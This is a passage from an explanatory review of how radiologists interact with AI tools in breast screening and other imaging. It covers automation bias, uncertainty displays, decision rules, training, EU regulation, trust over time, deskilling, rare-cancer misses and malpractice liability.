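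Raising the AI's threshold for marking a finding spares readers some false marks but leaves more cancers unmarked. Only a more accurate tool could reduce both false marks and unmarked cancers. Lowering the threshold gives readers more marks to check. In the British eye-tracking test, they took 34 seconds when there were four or more marks and 25 seconds when there were none, according to AuntMinnie. That test used a single threshold, so it can't show which threshold best balances false marks against unmarked cancers.

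Patterson and Kunar used text messages instead of marks because marks attract attention and cover some of the tissue, but wrong messages still influenced their volunteers.

### Showing how certain the tool is

If a tool shows only a score or a mark, its wrong results look as trustworthy as its right ones. Displaying uncertainty should help radiologists see when to rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America. The display places each mammogram in one of three zones: reliably positive, reliably negative, or uncertain. The uncertain zone comes with advice that radiologists use their own judgement.

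| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Women judged normal who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity figure as 93%.)

This is a very large improvement, but the test was unlike screening. Without AI, a third of the women judged normal had cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening programme, so the test set must have contained many cancers. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A 33-point gain in sensitivity with no loss of specificity would normally raise the AUC noticeably, so the study was probably too small to show whether false alarms increased. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

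A tool can also class a wrong prediction as certain. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a related method, in which software decides the cases where its prediction is classed as certain and radiologists read the rest, 61.9% of the total. The method measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the estimated chance of cancer is 50% and falls towards zero as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. One 52-year-old woman had an in-situ cancer that the second of two radiologists had found suspicious. The software gave her a low score and classed its prediction as certain, so under this method she would not have been recalled. Researchers calculated these results for past mammograms and did not test how readers respond to a display of uncertainty.

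Showing the AI's certainty may also increase radiologists' trust in a wrong answer. The four radiologists in the study by Jungmann and colleagues said that a certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to reconsider their first decision. The network's certainty was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### Combining judgements by rule

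Another approach is to have radiologists judge mammograms without AI advice, then combine their judgement with the tool's. In the preprint *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI tool judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI result decides.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to more than 41,000 stored judgements in ten sets. Four sets came from medicine (skin cancer and colonoscopy) and the others from tasks such as spotting fake videos. None involved mammograms, and nobody worked under the rule. The rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

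The advantage depends on the tool usually being right.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rule compared with AI advice | 10.4 points higher | 11.9 points lower |
| Advised people who ended up with the right answer after disagreeing with the AI | 34% | 80% |
| Second people who chose the right answer after a disagreement | 71% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion tended to keep it. This protected them from bad advice but, as with the vets who answered first, also made them ignore much of the good advice. If the gaps in the first row stayed the same, the rule would do better overall whenever the tool was right more than about 53% of the time. In these ten sets, the tool was right 77% of the time.

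For mammograms, the rule's effect on cancers that the tool misses would matter most. Suppose each reader working without AI catches 71% of these cancers, as in the British test, and the readers' mistakes are independent. Under the rule, both readers must suspect cancer for the woman to be recalled, so they would catch 50% of these cancers (0.71 × 0.71). That is more than the 39% that readers caught with AI, but less than the 71% that one reader catches alone. If the tool flags the cancer, only one reader needs to suspect it, and the two would catch 92%.

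Screening programmes that use AI as a second reader do something similar, except that their arbiters usually see the tool's marks. Hiding the marks would keep the final judgement independent but make faint cancers harder for the arbiter to find. The extra work would probably be less than in Berger and colleagues' data, where 22–49% of cases needed a second person. In the simulation of five English services, about 10% of examinations went to arbitration.

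### Training, warnings and records of disagreement

The large screening studies compared reading with and without AI, not different kinds of training, so they can't show which kind works. MASAI's readers had a special instruction for the highest-scoring mammograms, and ASSURE's radiologists had two months to learn the system before their results counted.

A smaller study from Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, describes its readers' preparation in more detail. Four radiologists, who would read mammograms after either a colleague or an AI tool, had a 30-minute session with ten practice cases and received a one-page summary of the tool's accuracy and common failures. All four had the same preparation, so the study can't show how much it helped.

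The study randomly varied whether the radiologists knew who had read the mammograms first. When they knew it was AI, they corrected its mistakes in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Most of the AI mistakes they corrected were false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 cancers the tool had correctly marked. They rejected 63% of its false marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Training could focus on the mistakes readers find hardest to recognise.

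General warnings have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told participants about the software's benefits or failings before they searched mammograms. A mild message made no difference, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, even when cancers were rarer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists videos about AI's strengths, its weaknesses, or both, and found no significant difference in their errors. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a study using lung CT scans, the type of introductory tutorial also made no significant difference to radiologists' assessments.

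The Milan team recommends training on common AI failures and on cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, but their experiment did not test such training. Pesapane also suggests that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they overrule the tool or its result overrides theirs. After a year, the notes should show where the tool fails in their department.

One radiologist's notes would contain few of the most serious failures. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 25 cancers that screening can find. If the tool misses a tenth of them, the notes would include only two or three such misses a year. A department would therefore need to pool its readers' records and add interval cancers later, because a cancer that both the reader and the tool missed leaves no disagreement to record.

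### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include AI tools for mammography, to supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. It does not prescribe a particular display, reading order or training course. A warning in the instructions might raise awareness, but in the experiments above, mild warnings and videos did little to change readers' behavior.

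The requirement does not yet apply to these tools. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

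## How do trust, skill and liability change the way radiologists use AI over time?

Many experiments with AI have tested radiologists who had hardly used it. In the London arbitration study, only one of the 22 readers had any experience with AI, and they prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases, according to Warren and colleagues. A radiologist who has used the same tool for three years may trust it more or less than a newcomer, and may read differently on days without it. Few mammography studies have followed readers for that long, so much of the evidence comes from lung scans, chest X-rays and colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

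### Trust in a tool for lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows an American hospital system as it introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and the tool was in use for just over half the scans.

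Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They rejected only 2–3% of its negative findings throughout.

The radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, and add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. With any of these explanations, diagnoses should have risen by about two per 100 scans, because the tool flagged 10.7% of scans and radiologists accepted another 18% of those flags. But radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before AI and 10.3% with it. Part of the rise in agreement may therefore have come from different patients or different flags. For example, the share of scans from emergency departments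 rose from 56% to 75%.

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which gives a partial check on the disagreements.

| First scan | Patients scanned again | Both found no clot the second time | Both found a clot the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool found a clot | 26 | 17 (65%) | 8 (31%) |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 (54%) | 7 (15%) |

(The patient numbers are worked out from the published percentages.)

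In the first row, the 17 clear scans suggest that radiologists were often right to reject the flag. The other eight patients may have had a clot that the radiologist missed, or a new one may have formed. Clots can dissolve with treatment, so a clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the tool both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. The follow-up results also combine all the years, so they can't show whether radiologists rejected flags more accurately in the second year than in the first. Independent experts would have to reread flagged scans from each year to find out.

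Radiologists also differed widely in how often they inspected the tool's alerts by pointing the cursor at them. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of the tool's positive findings, while those who inspected the fewest (8%) and the most (45%) both accepted about 81%. These two groups may have rejected findings at the same rate for different reasons, with those who inspected the fewest ignoring the tool and those who inspected the most checking it closely.

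### Would trust grow in the same way in breast screening?

Radiologists confirmed 84% of the lung clots the AI tool flagged, but only one in 14 women with the top AI score in MASAI, the Swedish trial, had cancer. Screening radiologists may therefore come to trust AI most when it marks nothing, which would make them more likely to miss the cancers it misses. They also get slower feedback on missed cancers.

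There is little evidence from mammography on how radiologists' use of AI changes over time. In MASAI, the gain in detection grew during the trial, which is consistent with growing trust but could be due to chance. With CAD, the older software that marks suspicious areas, excluding each radiologist's first year of use did not change the results. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* describes a service in Israel where, after training, each radiologist chose how to use the tool. Radiologists who have used AI for the same number of years may therefore have learned quite different habits.

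Radiologists can also keep trusting an AI tool after its performance gets worse. In an editorial quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to a good tool might not notice when an update to the tool or the mammography machine changes how well the tool performs.

### Who gains most from AI?

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia, on chest X-rays with and without AI. Martin treated estimates above 50% as a "yes" and compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experts. On average, agreement with the experts was only slightly higher with AI (90.6%) than without it (90.1%).

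Martin then looked at each radiologist's calibration, which is how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% is 80% confident that it is absent. A radiologist whose confidence averages 95% but who is right only 88% of the time is overconfident by seven percentage points.

Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI than others with similar calibration. Those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than others with similar accuracy. Martin measured accuracy and calibration on different cases from those used to measure the gain, so that a single bad reading could not both lower a radiologist's measured skill and inflate their measured gain.

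This pattern makes sense, because less accurate radiologists have more mistakes to correct and well-calibrated ones know better when they need help. But the calibration result is no longer statistically significant when Martin uses another common measure of calibration or looks only at a subset of 140 radiologists. The study also can't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own confidence better would help them use AI.

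*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Some performed noticeably worse with AI, and neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit.

In mammography, less specialised readers have often gained more from AI, as general radiologists did in the American deployment of DeepHealth's software. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, reports that AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points among junior trainees, 8.7 among senior trainees and 2.0 among consultants, though the last gain could be due to chance. No mammography study appears to have tested whether calibration matters.

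### Does unaided skill fade?

The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

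Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the fall in the detection rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against blaming AI alone. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

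Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the tool's marks and searched less carefully on days without them.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

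| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last columns could be due to chance. For experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

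The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors still used it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A breast screening service whose AI broke down would be more like the Polish centres, because its radiologists would have to start reading unaided right away.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may reasonably put less effort into a task that a tool does reliably and more into other tasks. They see a danger only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate records of performance with and without it.

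### Is there a direct test in mammography?

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review whose search ended in August 2026, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence that unaided performance falls after routine AI use. No equivalent study of mammography seems to exist, but earlier results provide hints. The American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD caught 89.6% of cancers without it, so using the software had not obviously harmed their unaided reading.

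The other hint comes from MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read both groups' mammograms, so the control group's readers were regular AI users working without AI, like the Polish doctors. In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues point out that such an arrangement could exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors worse at working without it.

The published counts from the MASAI trial show little sign that radiologists got worse at reading without AI. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, readers found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group. Among the next roughly 13,000 women in the control group, they found 59 cancers, or about 4.5 per 1,000. They would have found about 66 at the earlier rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2 per 1,000, so most of the growth in the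 gap between the groups came from finding more cancers with AI.

Because cancer is rare, a proper test would need about 64,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a one-fifth fall in the detection rate, as happened in Poland. A test in which radiologists read past mammograms with known outcomes would need far fewer women.

### Trainees who may never read alone

Experienced radiologists learned to read mammograms before AI arrived, but future trainees may not have that chance. Beger and colleagues distinguish losing a skill (deskilling) from never acquiring it (never-skilling) and from learning errors from the tool (mis-skilling). If AI clears most normal mammograms, trainees will also see fewer of the harmless variations they need to recognise.

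AI may also help trainees build skill, because it can give them feedback on every case, which a busy supervisor can't. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors did better while using AI but showed no clear gain after it was removed. Some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

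A tool's feedback can also be wrong, so a trainee who correctly suspects a cancer that the tool has missed might learn to ignore a real warning sign. Trainees could avoid this problem by practising on past mammograms with confirmed diagnoses, reading them first without AI and then with it. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend that colonoscopy trainees have regular sessions without AI and formal tests of their skills.

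### Why people miss rare cancers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Kunar cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. One explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and inspect less of the image.

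*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 past mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

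The two sessions differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the second was a test. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the normal mammograms in the test, compared with 20% in ordinary work, though the difference could be due to chance. The test may therefore have made them more willing to recall women without making them much better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

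Triage changes how common cancer is in each group of mammograms. In an editorial on the Dutch eye-tracking test, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, Jeremy Wolfe calculates that removing half of the examinations would only raise the share with cancer from 0.4% to 0.8%. But sorting examinations by AI score can create much larger differences. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the highest-scoring examinations but only about one in 5,000 of the low-scoring ones, and they knew which group they were reading.

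The prevalence effect would make readers miss more cancers among low-scoring examinations and fewer among high-scoring ones. This could benefit the programme overall, because readers find only one or two cancers among the low-scoring examinations for every 10,000 women screened. But a radiologist who read only low-scoring examinations, 5,000 a year, would find about one cancer a year. Giving every reader a mixture of low-scoring and high-scoring examinations would help them stay familiar with what cancer looks like.

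Evans and colleagues suggest that departments could routinely slip cases with known diagnoses into the workflow to check their readers. Departments could also test how well radiologists read without AI by hiding its output for some of those cases.

### Blame for dismissing a correct flag

If a radiologist dismisses an AI flag and the woman turns out to have cancer, the stored AI result could become evidence in a lawsuit. Researchers have studied how jurors might react, though with other kinds of scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the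 radiologist responsible if AI had detected the problem, but judged the radiologist less harshly when told the tool's error rates.

In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% sided against the radiologist in the first version and 52.9% in the second. The figure for a case without AI was 56.3%, which seems to come from the earlier experiment.

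Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect radiologists more from blame than from following wrong advice, which it did little to prevent in the Milan experiment. Real trials may turn out differently, because jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. In many countries, judges decide such cases without a jury.

Fear of blame could lead radiologists to recall more women, because they are less likely to be sued for recalling a healthy woman than for missing a cancer. Suppose a tool flags about 1,000 of the healthy women among 10,000 screened, and radiologists recall about 100 more of them to be safe. In the earlier example, this would raise the number of women recalled from 199 to about 300 and lower the share of them who had cancer from 25% to 17%.

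Nobody has shown that fear of blame makes radiologists recall more women when they use AI in screening. False alarms barely rose in the Swedish MASAI trial, but Swedish radiologists may worry less about lawsuits than American ones. General radiologists in the American deployment did recall more women with AI, but it's unclear from the study how much of the increase came from fear of blame and how much from real suspicion of cancer. The arbiters in the London study overruled most of the AI's false flags, but their decisions had no consequences for the women or for themselves.

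The AI tool's error rates could help defend a radiologist who is sued for dismissing one of its flags. In screening, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, and a court would need to know that to judge the decision fairly.

### What readers want from AI

There is little survey evidence from people who read screening mammograms. In the London study, readers complained about how the tool handled earlier images and calcifications, which suggests that they would want a tool that compares mammograms over time and marks fewer harmless calcifications. But nearly all of them were new to AI, so these are first impressions.

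People's opinions of AI might change as they use it. Beger and colleagues published three descriptions of a radiologist's job in 2035 and read the online comments from people in radiology and health technology. Commenters who already worked with AI tended to expect fewer jobs or worse conditions, while those who didn't were more optimistic. This is weak evidence because the commenters chose to take part and few were screen readers. Surveying the same screen readers before they start using AI and again two years later would give a better answer.
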